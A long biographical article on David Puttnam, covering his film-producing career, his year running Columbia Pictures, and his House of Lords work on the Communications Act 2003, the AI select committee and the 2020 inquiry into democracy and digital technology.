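# David Puttnam: film producer, Labour peer and voice on digital policy

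## Film producer and head of Columbia Pictures, to 1998

David Puttnam (born in London in 1941) is a British-Irish film producer who made films for about thirty years before entering Parliament. He produced *Chariots of Fire* and *The Killing Fields*, and ran the Hollywood studio Columbia Pictures for about a year from 1986. From 1997 until he retired in 2021, he sat as a Labour life peer in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, which revises bills and runs inquiries. A life peer is appointed for life and cannot pass the title to an heir. In the Lords he focused on education, media law and, later, artificial intelligence. In 2019 and 2020 he chaired a select committee on democracy and digital technology, a cross-party group that took evidence and published recommendations, which the government had to answer but did not have to accept. Puttnam now lives in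 Ireland, and in 2026 he was still commenting on the film industry and its use of AI.

### Learning the trade

A film producer finds a story, commissions a script, chooses a director, raises the money, watches how the crew spends it and helps to sell the finished film. In *Producers and Moguls in the British Film Industry, 1930-1980*, the film historian Andrew Spicer sorts British producers into moguls who ran whole companies, independents who tried to keep control of subject and budget, and artisans who made cheap films on tight schedules. People moved between these groups. Puttnam was an independent for almost all of his career, apart from one year as a mogul.

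Independent producers in Britain were always short of money. Spicer attributes this to a small home market, which forces any film with a larger budget to sell abroad, and to an industry in which distributors and cinema chains made most of the profit. Puttnam also remembers struggling to find money, and told Screen Daily that for at least twenty years he raced up and down the seafront at the Cannes festival "looking for that final little piece of the jigsaw puzzle".

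Puttnam, the son of a London news photographer, went to neither college nor film school, as Time's *Mr Puttnam Goes to Hollywood* (1986) noted. He spent five years at the advertising agency Collett Dickenson Pearce, then worked from 1966 to 1968 as an agent for photographers. He then joined another agent, Sandy Lieberson, in Goodtimes Enterprises, which made his first feature, *Melody* (1971), from a script by Alan Parker. By his account, the film business was almost impossible to break into, partly because of the unions and partly because people regarded him as a child at 30.

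Goodtimes had a hit with the rock and roll drama *That'll Be the Day* (1973). It also made documentaries, two of which used research done for an unmade film about Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, whom Puttnam and Lieberson first met in 1971. The partnership ended after *Lisztomania* (1975), a Ken Russell film that lost a lot of money. Parker wrote and directed *Bugsy Malone* (1976), a gangster musical with a cast of children and Puttnam's last film under the Goodtimes name.

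Puttnam then set up his own company, Enigma. He kept hiring directors from advertising, including Parker, Ridley Scott and Hugh Hudson, as BFI's *Chariots of Fire* recounts. Scott's first feature was Enigma's *The Duellists* (1977). Puttnam made *Midnight Express* (1978) for Columbia, with Parker directing. The film, about an American drug smuggler in a Turkish prison, did very well. Puttnam said in 2021 that it did not reflect him or his values, and that he made his next big success almost as an act of defiance.

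### How *Chariots of Fire* found its money

That success was *Chariots of Fire* (1981), which follows two British sprinters to the 1924 Olympics in Paris. Harold Abrahams is a Jewish student who runs to overcome prejudice, and Eric Liddell is a devout Scot who refuses to race on a Sunday. Puttnam came across Liddell in an old history of the Games while ill with flu in a rented house in California. He wanted a story about a man who follows his conscience, but he also wanted a winner. In conversation with the journalist Lorne Jackson, he concluded that he would not have cared about Liddell had he lost.

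The first money for *Chariots* came from Goldcrest, a London company that the Canadian banker Jake Eberts founded in 1977 to pay for development, the stage at which a producer puts together a script, a director, a cast and a budget. (The Independent's obituary, *Jake Eberts*, has Puttnam launching the company with him.) *My indecision is final*, the London Review of Books' review of Eberts's own history of Goldcrest, gives the Hollywood rate as about one film for every twenty developments, and the rate for a good independent backer as three or four in ten. Goldcrest paid only for the development of *Chariots*, then sold the project to Allied Stars, the film company of the Egyptian businessman Mohamed Al-Fayed, and kept a percentage of the profits.

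Twentieth Century-Fox then paid half the production budget in return for the right to distribute the film outside North America. Fox also wanted some recognisable American names, so Brad Davis and Dennis Christopher were cast as the American runners. Allied Stars put up the rest, but accounts differ on how much that was. One published budget is $5.5 million, or about £3 million, and another is £4,032,859, so Allied Stars' half would be about £1.5 million or £2 million. Another account says Al-Fayed invested £3 million for a 25% stake. That would be the whole of the smaller budget or three-quarters of the larger, which is inconsistent with Fox paying half. In an interview published by Taylor (2024), in *Chariots of Fire (1981) re-release*, Al-Fayed says nobody else would put money in. He doesn't mention Fox and describes Goldcrest as Puttnam's company, so he is probably unreliable on the details.

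The film took almost $59 million in the United States and Canada, then a record for an imported film. TCM's *Chariots of Fire* gives nearly the same sum as the worldwide total. This looks like a slip, because the British release brought in another £1.86 million after cinemas had taken their share. The larger budget figure is about $7.4 million at the exchange rate implied by the first, so the North American gross was between eight and eleven times what the film cost.

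The backers received much less than that. Cinema owners take their share first, and the remainder, called rentals, has to cover the distributor's costs before anyone shares a profit. Before the film was complete, Al-Fayed had swapped his stake for a share of the profits. Allied Stars earned $6 million.

The Film and TV Charity, which gives industry workers financial and mental-health support, has received at least £1 million from Puttnam's *Chariots* income over forty years, Screen Daily reports. It says this is 2.5% of the film's proceeds, which would total about £40 million if both figures are right. Puttnam thinks every successful British producer should give the same share, and cites how much the Harry Potter and Bond films would have raised.

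*Chariots* won four Academy Awards, including best picture, and Puttnam could now choose his subjects. *Local Hero* (1983) was a comedy about an American oil company trying to buy a Scottish village. *Cal* (1984) dealt with Northern Ireland and did poorly. *The Killing Fields* (1984), about two journalists caught up in the Khmer Rouge's seizure of Cambodia, cost $14.4 million and took $34.7 million.

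*The Mission* (1986), about Jesuits in South America, won the Palme d'Or at Cannes but lost a great deal of money. It cost almost £17 million and returned about £4.5 million in American rentals, according to the London Review of Books. The magazine's reviewer thought casting Robert De Niro was probably a mistake, because a star also raises the cost of everything around him. Stephen Vagg, in *Forgotten British Film Moguls*, counts the film among three costly productions that ruined Goldcrest, but says Puttnam ran it with far more discipline than was shown on the other two.

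### Columbia Pictures, 1986–1987

Coca-Cola had owned Columbia since 1982, and by 1986 the studio had gone two years without a major new hit. Time traced the approach to a lunch on 10 June, when Fay Vincent, chairman of the studio's parent company, raised Puttnam's name with Puttnam's lawyer. Vincent flew to London ten days later, and Puttnam wavered before accepting. The appointment seemed strange, since he had never worked for an American film company and had spent years attacking them for copying one another's hits. He told Time that he would be "shattered" if he could not look at Columbia's films with pride, and that nobody could be proud of three-quarters of what Hollywood made.

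Puttnam had asked for freedom in his work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merger Could Change Role of Columbia Chief*, his contract gave him considerable independence in film-making and still had two years to run in September 1987, which suggests a term of about three years. He planned to return to producing after five years. He described his mandate as designing a studio for the 1990s and working to "broaden the talent base".

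In practice this meant more films at lower cost, and fewer stars. The critic Jonathan Rosenbaum (1988), in *A Year at the Movies*, described the approach as an attempt to move power from stars and their agents back to directors and writers. Puttnam cut the average budget by about a quarter, from $14.4 million to $10.7 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *David Puttnam Back in the Movie Business With $50-Million Kitty* (1988). He oversaw a $270 million film programme over four years, planning at first for 15 to 18 films a year and later for 15. At 15 films a year, that would be only $4.5 million per film, less than half the reduced average budget, so the programme can only have covered some of the films or part of each film's cost. He also bought in small films such as Spike Lee's *School Daze*, and set up a department for films about real events, the only one at a major studio,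 as the Los Angeles Times' *A Surge of Reality Overtakes the Movies* noted.

Puttnam ran into trouble at Columbia by resisting "package" deals, in which a studio takes a script together with its stars and director at a single high price. He also let long-term arrangements lapse with three established producers, Ray Stark, Martin Ransohoff and Dan Melnick. Stark had produced *Annie* and *Funny Lady* for Columbia and was a close friend of Herbert Allen, an investment banker who sat on Coca-Cola's board. Puttnam also fell out with Bill Cosby over the comedy *Leonard Part 6*. Cosby had advertised Coca-Cola's products and was the highest-paid entertainer in America. When reporters asked about it, Puttnam said that all that mattered was how pleased Cosby was with the film, and that he had heard Cosby was very pleased.

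At the start of September 1987 Coca-Cola decided to merge Columbia with its other entertainment holdings, including a third of the rival studio Tri-Star, under Tri-Star's chairman, Victor Kaufman. Puttnam's feuds were one reason. Another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coke to Combine Columbia, Tri-Star, TV Film Holdings*, was an operating loss that summer after the failure of *Ishtar*, a Dustin Hoffman and Warren Beatty comedy already in production before Puttnam arrived. Coca-Cola wrote off more than $25 million on the film. Its two top executives assured Puttnam over breakfast that both studios would go on making films, but he would now answer to Kaufman, whom he had met twice.

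He resigned within the month. Time's *His Chariot Flames Out* described the resignation as forced. Sources give different dates for his departure. The British Entertainment History Project's profile *David Puttnam* and his own website say he was at Columbia until 1988, while a 1988 newspaper report says he resigned in October after 15 months. The strongest evidence is the speech in which he told his staff, which the Los Angeles Times' *Movies* (1987) dates to 28 September 1987. The 15 months fit if counted from his hiring in June 1986 rather than from late that summer, when he took over. The 1988 date is probably that of his move home from California.

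Puttnam's explanation, in a press-kit interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *David Puttnam--a Wiser and, It All Seems, Sadder Man* (1988), was partly cultural. He admitted to one "serious technical error", which was bringing a European habit of arguing in public to a business that settles its differences in private. He said actors, writers and directors had urged him to speak out about quality and cost, then did not back him. The columnist mostly agreed, having found only two directors willing to defend Puttnam on the record. The columnist also saw a second mistake: Puttnam used "quality" to mean that a film was good, while the other studio heads used it to mean that it would sell. One of them said Puttnam "should have just kept his mouth shut", though he agreed with almost everything Puttnam had been saying.

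Columbia's new management gave its side to the trade paper Variety in 1988. According to its figures, relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *Puttnam vs. Columbia . . . the Sequel*, 33 films on Puttnam's slate had cost $432 million, including advertising, and had so far sold $112 million worth of tickets. These totals overstate his failure, because 18 of the films had not yet opened and he had inherited some of the rest. Even so, the 15 released films had averaged about $7.5 million in ticket sales, before cinemas took their share, against an average cost of about $13 million across the slate.

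The merged company then announced an expected loss of $105 million over two and a half months, largely from write-offs on Puttnam-era films, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia's New Business Plan May Limit Profit*. Kaufman said that 10 to 15 titles were affected. One was *Hope and Glory*, a best-picture nominee that had taken $8.3 million. New managers have an obvious reason to book their predecessor's losses early and in full, and Rosenbaum saw a pronounced desire in Hollywood to discredit what Puttnam had tried. But the films did lose money, and nobody can know how a slate he had chosen from the start and stayed to release would have done. Coca-Cola still did well, as it stood to receive about $1.5 billion before tax when Sony bought Columbia two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

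### Back to producing, and out

In September 1988 Puttnam announced in London that he had $50 million for new films from Warner Bros., the Japanese media group Fujisankei, British Satellite Broadcasting and the investment bank County NatWest Ventures. The four-year deal called for three films in the first two years. He told the press conference that Columbia had taught him "to resist ideologies" and, when asked for the most valuable lesson, said it was not to be too frank at press conferences. He had dropped the campaign against stars but kept his views on cost, and set a ceiling of $20 million a film.

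The first result was *Memphis Belle* (1990), about an American bomber crew in the Second World War, which he made with Catherine Wyler, the former head of his nonfiction department at Columbia. He followed it with *Meeting Venus* (1991), *Being Human* (1994), *War of the Buttons* (1994) and *My Life So Far*. He has said that he came back from California feeling European, and he helped to found the European Film Academy.

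He stopped producing in 1998. BAFTA, the British film and television academy, says he wanted to concentrate on public policy, specifically education, the environment and the creative and communications industries. He had entered the Lords the year before. A shortage of films made with integrity had also put him off the business in the late 1990s, and when he accepted BAFTA's Fellowship in 2006, he praised the film-makers of the day for making such films. He returned once, in 2015, to take charge of preparations for a film about the Arctic 30, the Greenpeace activists and journalists whom Russia had jailed in 2013. He gave that up in 2019 to chair the Lords inquiry into democracy and digital technology.

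## Education, media law and artificial intelligence in the House of Lords, 1997–2019

Puttnam became a Labour life peer on 27 October 1997, almost six months after Tony Blair's government took office. Prime ministers nominate most life peers, and Blair needed more Labour peers because the Conservatives still far outnumbered them in the Lords. In 1998 Puttnam appeared on a list of Labour's largest private donors. The list came out after he received his peerage, so it is weak evidence that his donations influenced the appointment.

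Puttnam's early work in this period was in education. He advised the education department, and in 1998 he founded the National Teaching Awards and became their first chairman. From 2000 to 2002 he was the founding chairman of the General Teaching Council, a new professional body that kept the register of teachers in England. He also chaired NESTA, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, from 1998 to 2003, when it used lottery money to support inventors, scientists and artists. He was chancellor, or ceremonial head, of the University of Sunderland from 1997 to 2007.

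Sources disagree about when Puttnam was chancellor of the Open University, which teaches mainly at a distance. One gives 2006 to 2017, another 3 October 2007 to 12 March 2014. The 2017 end date must be wrong, since Martha Lane Fox succeeded him in 2014. The start date is less certain, but 2006 may be the year the university chose him.

### The Communications Bill

Puttnam's largest piece of work in his first decade as a peer was on media law. In May 2002 the government published a draft Communications Bill, which relaxed the rules on who could own British media and set out the duties of a new regulator, Ofcom. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the draft still barred a company with 20% of the national newspaper market from owning more than 20% of a service of ITV, the main commercial channel. It could, however, buy the smaller Channel 5. The draft also opened British television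 to owners from outside Europe.

Puttnam chaired the joint committee of 12 MPs and peers that examined the draft. Press Gazette's *Puttnam* noted that its members included Lord Hussey, who had run Times Newspapers and later chaired the BBC. The committee reported on 31 July 2002 and opposed both changes. On foreign ownership, it mainly sought a delay so that Ofcom and the competition authorities could examine the question first. Puttnam said his committee was "far from rejecting the case for foreign ownership", as quoted in The Media Leader's *Committee Advises Government To Rethink Media Ownership*. Chris Smith, in *Never say never to foreign ownership*, complained that the press had missed both this position and the committee's proposal for a "plurality test" (whether the media have enough separate owners and voices) to sit alongside competition policy.

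The committee was firmer on newspaper owners, and most people thought its objection was aimed at Rupert Murdoch, whose News International published The Sun and The Times. The Independent's *The next instalment* called the disputed clause the one "that allows Rupert Murdoch to buy Channel 5", and traced the Bill's key measures to Downing Street rather than to the two departments sponsoring it. Puttnam made his own case in more general terms. His *Public Service* reproduces a passage from the 2002 Edinburgh Television Festival in which he warned of the need to "prevent any single 'gatekeeper' from accruing an excess of influence".

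Tessa Jowell, the culture secretary, replied that Channel 5 was too small to worry about. She told MPs that it had 6% of the audience and reached only 80% of the country, and that the ITV rule would stay (Hansard, 16 December 2002). But the Labour MP Chris Mullin asked what would stop Murdoch from buying Channel 5 and promoting it through his other businesses until it overtook ITV (Hansard, 10 March 2003). Kim Howells, the minister who answered him, rather undercut Jowell's argument by saying the government hoped new investment would make Channel 5 grow.

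Puttnam later explained his motives to the Lords Select Committee on Communications (2008). He had watched thirty years of mergers in the film industry, all justified on economic grounds, and had concluded that the audience almost always got "a raw deal". He gave the example of a late-1950s scheme in which British film companies pooled money to buy the television rights to films and keep them off television, to stop the new medium from taking hold. He also thought that a market that supplies bad information does more harm than one that supplies a bad product, because people decide how to live and vote based on what they have been told.

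### Citizens as well as consumers

His amendments on Ofcom's duties followed the same reasoning. A regulator that looks after consumers checks whether they have choice and a fair price. Citizens also need things they may never pay for directly, such as accurate news from more than one source, and a regulator concerned only with markets could neglect those.

According to Puttnam, officials removed the word "citizens" from his committee's draft, saying that English law had no place for it. He said they found a way to include it only when Jowell refused to argue in the Commons that the British were not citizens. He exaggerated in adding that no other British legislation uses the word, since the British Nationality Act 1981 is largely about who counts as a British citizen.

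On 29 April 2003 Puttnam opened the Lords' detailed debate on the Communications Bill with an amendment to Ofcom's general duties, which he said was meant to settle "which moral universe this Bill is intended to inhabit", according to Hansard. The Lords later voted 174 to 74 for Ofcom to put more weight on the rights of ordinary people, The Media Leader reported. The government gave way in July, with the support of Puttnam and Ofcom's chairman. The Communications Act 2003 makes it Ofcom's principal duty to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and of consumers in the relevant markets.

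### The compromise of July 2003

Ministers found media ownership harder to concede. In *Communications Bill*, a memo from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport to Blair, they warned that the Lords would probably defeat them on foreign ownership, Channel 5 and the plurality test. They also saw a way out, because Puttnam and the Conservative peer Peta Buscombe had each suggested that they would support the government on foreign ownership and Channel 5 if it backed the test.

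Puttnam bargained hard. An official note of one meeting, in the Discover Leveson archive of papers from the later public inquiry into the press, records that a minister offered to "consider" his amendment and Puttnam replied that he would accept only its exact text. He was in a strong position because the government wanted the Bill passed before Parliament's summer break in July and peers from every party were threatening to vote it down.

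The government announced its concession on 2 July 2003. Hansard for that day records that the peer who had tabled an amendment on Channel 5 withdrew it, citing the minister's statement. Ministers won the vote on foreign ownership by only 11, with half of Labour's peers withholding support and the Conservative front bench helping the government, as a peer complained in Hansard's *Communications Bill*.

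John Whittingdale, the Conservative culture spokesman, called the deal a "humiliating surrender" in The Media Leader's *Tories Attack 'Humiliating' Communications Bill U-Turn*. Jowell later wrote that the test had improved the Bill. But Puttnam had traded a fixed rule, binding on every minister, for a test that a minister could choose whether to use. Murdoch never bought Channel 5, so the test was never applied to the case that had caused the row.

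### How the public interest test works

Britain's competition authorities normally judge mergers without ministers taking part. The 2003 Act added a public interest test for media mergers by amending the Enterprise Act 2002, which already had a similar arrangement for national security. Puttnam called the requirement to pass both the competition and public interest tests a "double lock". He credited it to Andrew Lansley, a Conservative MP on his committee, who had noticed that the two Bills were going through Parliament at about the same time.

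The Select Committee on Communications listed three considerations for broadcasting and cross-media mergers. Each audience should have a sufficient plurality of people controlling the media that serve it, a wide range of high-quality broadcasting should be available across the country, and owners should have a genuine commitment to broadcasting standards. The considerations for newspaper mergers are looser and concern a plurality of views rather than of owners.

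A case goes through these stages:

1. The secretary of state issues an intervention notice, naming the public interest concern.
2. Ofcom reports on that concern, while the competition authority reports on competition.
3. The secretary of state decides whether to send the merger for a full investigation.
4. The competition authority investigates and recommends whether to allow the merger, block it or attach conditions.
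5. The secretary of state makes the final decision on the public interest, which the companies can challenge in court.

Ofcom advises on the test but does not decide it. This concerned the Lords committee in 2008, because only ministers could start a case and ministers of every party try to stay on good terms with media owners. The committee recommended giving Ofcom the same power. Puttnam doubted that ministers wanted the job. After talking to the business secretary, he thought the minister would like the whole thing "a million miles away from him".

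The committee also thought the government planned to use the test too narrowly. Official guidance mostly confined it to cases where the 2003 Act had removed an ownership rule completely, so a minister would probably not have applied it to a large internet company buying into British news. Puttnam had raised the influence of such companies in his written evidence, and the committee recommended that the test apply to them.

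By then ministers had used the test once, after the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, in which Murdoch's company was the largest shareholder, bought 17.9% of ITV. Ofcom concluded that there might no longer be enough separate owners of national news. The Competition Commission disagreed but found that the purchase harmed competition. The business secretary told BSkyB to cut its stake to below 7.5%. Puttnam said he was broadly satisfied with how the test had worked, though he would have preferred BSkyB to sell its whole stake.

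In December 2016 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox bid £11.7 billion for the 61% of Sky, formerly BSkyB, that it did not already own. Karen Bradley, the culture secretary, issued an intervention notice in March 2017 on plurality and broadcasting standards, and the European Commission then cleared the bid on competition grounds. Ofcom advised a full investigation of plurality only, but in September Bradley referred both questions to the Competition and Markets Authority, which had replaced the Competition Commission. The authority found no problem with Fox's commitment to standards, but concluded that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over British news. In June 2018 Bradley's successor, Matt Hancock, agreed that the deal could go ahead only if Sky News went to a separate owner. The American company Comcast then outbid Fox for Sky.

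The Fox–Sky case is the best evidence that Puttnam's amendment mattered. If the bid had been judged on competition grounds alone, Fox could have bought all of Sky, including Sky News. But the public interest test was slow, with more than a year between Bradley's notice and Hancock's decision. Witnesses had already complained about the test's slowness in 2008.

### Parliament, climate and Ireland

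Puttnam's other posts over these years had less effect on the law. In 2004 and 2005 he chaired a commission for the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, on how Parliament communicates with the public. In its final report, the commission called on all the parties to commit to renewing parliamentary life. In 2007 he chaired the joint committee on the draft Climate Change Bill, as he had for the Communications Bill five years earlier. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a legally binding target for cutting the UK's emissions.

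Puttnam was Ireland's first Digital Champion from 2012 to 2017, appointed by the communications minister, Pat Rabbitte. His job was to encourage people to go online and to promote digital skills in schools, and he contributed to a national digital strategy. He has said the role also meant dealing with some of the problems the digital world was creating. Over the same five years he was the British prime minister's trade envoy to Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar.

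### The Lords committee on artificial intelligence

In 2017 the Lords set up a select committee on the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. UK Parliament's *Lord Puttnam* lists Puttnam as a member from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018. The committee published its report in April 2018, so his membership probably ended because the members had finished their work.

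Puttnam was present on 31 October 2017 when the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence discussed who should own data, but the transcript in its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records no questions from him. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told members she was investigating how campaigns had used personal data to target voters, including in the Brexit referendum. Another member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, called the issues "absolutely huge for democracy". Less than two years later, Puttnam chaired an inquiry into the same subject.

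Two weeks after that session, Puttnam voiced his worry in a Lords debate on the Data Protection Bill. After sitting silent for four and a half hours, he said, "This is a massive issue". He added that his work on the AI committee had left him searching for a comparison that would convey how serious the coming world would be (Parallel Parliament, 2017).

On 12 December, Puttnam asked witnesses how schools should balance computer science with other subjects, and how they could keep the arts from being crowded out just when employers were looking for more creativity. Before the inquiry he had reread C. P. Snow's *The Two Cultures*, on the gulf between scientists and people educated in the humanities, and was dismayed at how little had changed. He also brought up a phrase he had heard and liked, "the family of jobs". An anaesthetist is rarely also a surgeon, and he thought schools should teach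 children that many good jobs depend on four or five other people doing complementary ones.

All three witnesses agreed with him about breadth. The education writer Graham Brown-Martin, whom Puttnam described as an ally of twenty years, said the number of students taking drama had fallen by 24% after recent changes to how England measures its schools. He feared that schools were training children to compete with machines. Miles Berry, who trains computing teachers, blamed league tables, and wondered what would happen if art and music counted in them as much as physics does. The session didn't really test Puttnam's view, because nobody argued for spending more of the timetable on computing at the expense of the arts.

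The report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (HL Paper 100), made 74 recommendations. Clement-Jones summarised them for the Lords in a debate in November 2018, which Parallel Parliament (2018) reproduces. They included:

- a national policy framework for AI, and a growth fund for smaller companies
- a review of whether big technology companies were monopolising data
- new ways to audit the datasets used in AI, so that old prejudices did not find their way into automated decisions
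- a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them
- large investment in retraining, and the ethical use of technology as part of the school curriculum.

The committee preferred to leave AI regulation to existing bodies, such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner, rather than create a new regulator. It proposed five principles as the basis of a shared code: AI should be developed for the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should not weaken people's data rights or privacy; everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it; and no AI should have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

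The tone was much calmer than Puttnam's had been in the Data Protection debate. Clement-Jones said the members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" and believed the risks could be avoided or reduced. Puttnam seems to have been content with that. His website says he was very pleased to have been involved, and repeats the committee's conclusion that Britain could lead the world in AI by putting ethics at the centre. Clement-Jones also said the skills of the future would be "as much creative as scientific". Puttnam had argued something close to this in December, though so had several witnesses and other members.

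Puttnam was abroad for the debate. Clement-Jones called the government's response a "mixed scorecard". He said the government had accepted the need for an ethical approach and appointed a chair for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but the education department seemed to have little understanding of why creative and critical thinking mattered. In 2026 the UK still broadly follows the committee's preferred approach of having existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, though the government's AI Security Institute now tests the most capable models.

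## The Lords inquiry into democracy and digital technology, 2019–2020

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies on 13 June 2019, with Puttnam as chair. Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers sat on it alongside crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The philosopher Onora O'Neill was its first witness, on 16 July, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2019).

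Political events repeatedly interrupted the inquiry. The government suspended Parliament in September 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled the suspension void. The committee then ceased to exist from the dissolution of Parliament for the December general election until January. Later, its members had to work from home because of the pandemic. The Conservatives refused to appear in person to explain how they campaigned online, and Labour pulled out the day before it was due to give evidence.

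The committee heard 66 witnesses and received 83 written submissions. On 29 June 2020 it published its unanimous report, *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (House of Lords, 2020), with 45 recommendations. The committee ceased to exist the same day, according to the House of Lords' *Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee* page, so its members could not press the government on the recommendations as a committee.

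The title of the inquiry's report was originally going to say "Restoration". Puttnam (2021), in *Lord Puttnam announces retirement from House of Lords*, recalled that he changed it to "Resurrection" in the final draft because the evidence was "so damning". The new word implied that public trust was dead, a much bigger claim than that it was damaged.

### From false information to lost trust

In his foreword, Puttnam described a "pandemic" of misinformation and disinformation. Both are false content, but people who spread disinformation mean to deceive. O'Neill gave the example of a person who says the moon is made of blue cheese, which is misinformation if they believe it and disinformation if they know it is false. The committee wanted the law to cover both, because a false cure is just as dangerous when the person recommending it believes in it.

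Puttnam reasoned that people who see enough false content no longer know whom to believe, and that public trust then collapses. He warned that "without trust democracy as we know it will simply decline into irrelevance". He did not explain why lost trust would have this effect, but presumably people who believe nobody stop voting or stop accepting the results. He also worried about the power of a few "unelected and unaccountable digital corporations" over the flow of information. He had warned similarly about newspaper and television owners in 2002.

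The best support for this argument came from the fact-checking charity Full Fact's research on public attitudes during the 2019 election. In it, 17% of people said false and misleading claims had made them less likely to vote. This figure is self-reported, so it doesn't show that turnout fell.

Other evidence in the House of Lords report is hard to reconcile with the foreword. The share of the public who trusted politicians to tell the truth had stayed below a quarter since 1983, so the distrust is older than social media. People also still distinguished between sources. For news about COVID-19, 87% trusted scientists, doctors and health experts, 60% trusted established news organisations and only 14% trusted social media. The committee conceded that misinformation was not clearly worse online than offline. The television station London Live, for example, had let the conspiracy theorist David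 Icke talk about the pandemic for 80 minutes, largely unchallenged.

Puttnam's public statements were even blunter. At the launch he said that trust "is collapsing", according to the UK Parliament's *Democracy under threat from 'pandemic of misinformation' online, say Lords Committee*. Three weeks later he wanted platforms to answer for "the harmful lies they spread", as quoted in the UK Parliament's *Lord Puttnam response to DCMS Committee report on COVID-19 misinformation*. The word "lies" implies intent, so it blurs his committee's own distinction. The committee's members also used strong language, jointly calling misinformation an existential issue for democracy. But when they examined whether platforms polarise people and degrade debate, they found the evidence "far from strong enough to support effective regulation".

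### Adverts, bubbles and outrage

The committee used "platform" to mean a service such as Facebook, YouTube or Google Search, which connects users with content it did not create. A platform's recommendation algorithm is the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. The committee regarded this ranking as effectively an editorial decision, and examined several ways platforms might be harming politics.

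The inquiry considered microtargeting, in which campaigns use personal data to send different adverts to small groups of voters. Martin Moore of King's College London said that a campaign could put out 50,000 to 100,000 adverts a day on Facebook, testing versions to see which did better. It is much harder to find out whether the adverts change votes, because elections are rare and the ballot is secret, whereas a company can check its sales.

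Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the advertising industry had an interest in hiding how little its online adverts achieved. Ben Scott of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, was more worried. He said researchers had long struggled to find a specific effect of advertising, yet brands that stop advertising lose market share.

The committee concluded that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had produced no robust evidence of the power over voters it had boasted of. Parties also use large sets of personal data to target leaflets, and the committee saw no case yet for treating online adverts differently. It still thought microtargeting had damaged trust, because people had come to see technology as a tool for subverting democracy. By that reasoning, exaggerating the threat also damages trust. McGuinness made this point about Russian interference, saying that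 people who talk up the threat do hostile governments' work for them. Puttnam's foreword could be open to the same criticism.

A filter bubble supposedly forms when an algorithm shows someone only one type of content, whereas people in an echo chamber choose like-minded company themselves. The government had cited filter bubbles in its Online Harms White Paper, the 2019 plan for regulating platforms. Witnesses thought the problem was exaggerated. Helen Margetts of Oxford University said that most social media users see a wider variety of news sources than non-users do, and that someone who relied on a single outlet such as Fox News or the Daily Express would be in the perfect echo chamber. Cristian Vaccari of Loughborough University had found that people were more likely to meet opposing views online than face to face.

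The exceptions were mainly among older people and parts of the American right. The committee advised the government against requiring platforms to show users a wider range of views, and asked for more research into how platforms' design affects people.

Witnesses were more divided on whether platforms profit from outrage. Platforms sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay. Jennifer Cobbe of Cambridge University said platforms therefore promote content that is shocking, controversial or extreme. Vaccari replied that the biggest "outrage factory" in the United States was Fox News, and that people shared its stories on Facebook more than those of any other news source. Facebook argued that an ugly atmosphere does not make people click on adverts, and advertisers said they did not want to appear next to dangerous content.

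The committee accepted the advertisers' point and concluded that spreading outrageous content was not in platforms' "ultimate business interest". This doesn't follow, because a platform can use an infuriating post to keep someone scrolling and then show the advert beside something else. An earlier chapter had taken the business-model argument more seriously, citing credible accounts that platforms knew about the problem and were reluctant to make all the changes needed to fix it. Puttnam said at the launch that platforms were "continuing to profit" from harmful content, which was plausible but unproven on the evidence his committee had.

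### How Google trains a ranking system

Much of the uncertainty came from secrecy, because independent researchers could not get the data they needed. The committee learned most about Google Search. Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president, explained how the company ranks web pages:

1. Google sets out what makes a good website in a document of 168 pages.
2. About 10,000 people rate sample pages, and a page may get as many as nine ratings.
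3. Google uses the rated pages to train a machine-learning system, which learns to reproduce the raters' judgements.
4. The system then scores all the pages that Google has indexed, which run into the billions.
5. When someone searches, Google combines these scores with other information to put the results in order.

The committee pointed out that Google's algorithmic ratings came from people's subjective views of the truth, even though Google liked to contrast the two.

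The software also makes mistakes that no human rater would. In late 2019, Google told anyone who asked whether Muslims pay council tax that, according to Full Fact, they do not. Full Fact had published a page checking that false claim, and Google's software had picked out the claim instead of the verdict. Cerf told the committee that machine-learning systems can be brittle, a reply the members called "intellectually remote".

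The committee learned much less about YouTube, which Google owns, than about Google Search. YouTube leaves some "borderline" videos out of its recommendations, and Google said that its raters used the same published criteria for YouTube as for Search. But all the examples in those criteria came from Search, and the criteria rated quality on a scale from low to high, whereas YouTube needed a yes-or-no decision on whether a video was borderline. The committee strongly suspected that Google had a different document for YouTube. When members asked how Google decided what was borderline, it referred them to YouTube's community guidelines, which do not explain the process. Google also did not name the outside experts who help it decide which sources are authoritative.

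Outside researchers cannot fill the gap, because YouTube bases its recommendations on what each person has already watched. They can see only what it recommends to a visitor with no history or to a profile they have made up. Researchers on both sides of the debate about whether YouTube radicalises people agree that they lack data on personalised recommendations.

Katie O'Donovan, who ran Google's public policy in the UK, explained the secrecy by saying that Google had published a paper on its search algorithm in its early days, and websites quickly began paying to game the system. Cobbe answered that a regulator could see the details without passing them on. Alaphia Zoyab of the campaign group Avaaz added that regulators see commercially sensitive information all the time. This is the most persuasive argument in the chapter because it accepts Google's concern about publishing the details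 and still lets a regulator examine them.

### What the committee proposed

The White Paper had already suggested a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm. Ofcom was likely to enforce it. Ministers wanted the duty to cover only harm to individuals, but the committee wanted it to extend to "actions which undermine democracy", including harm with no particular victim. It asked the government to introduce the law within a year.

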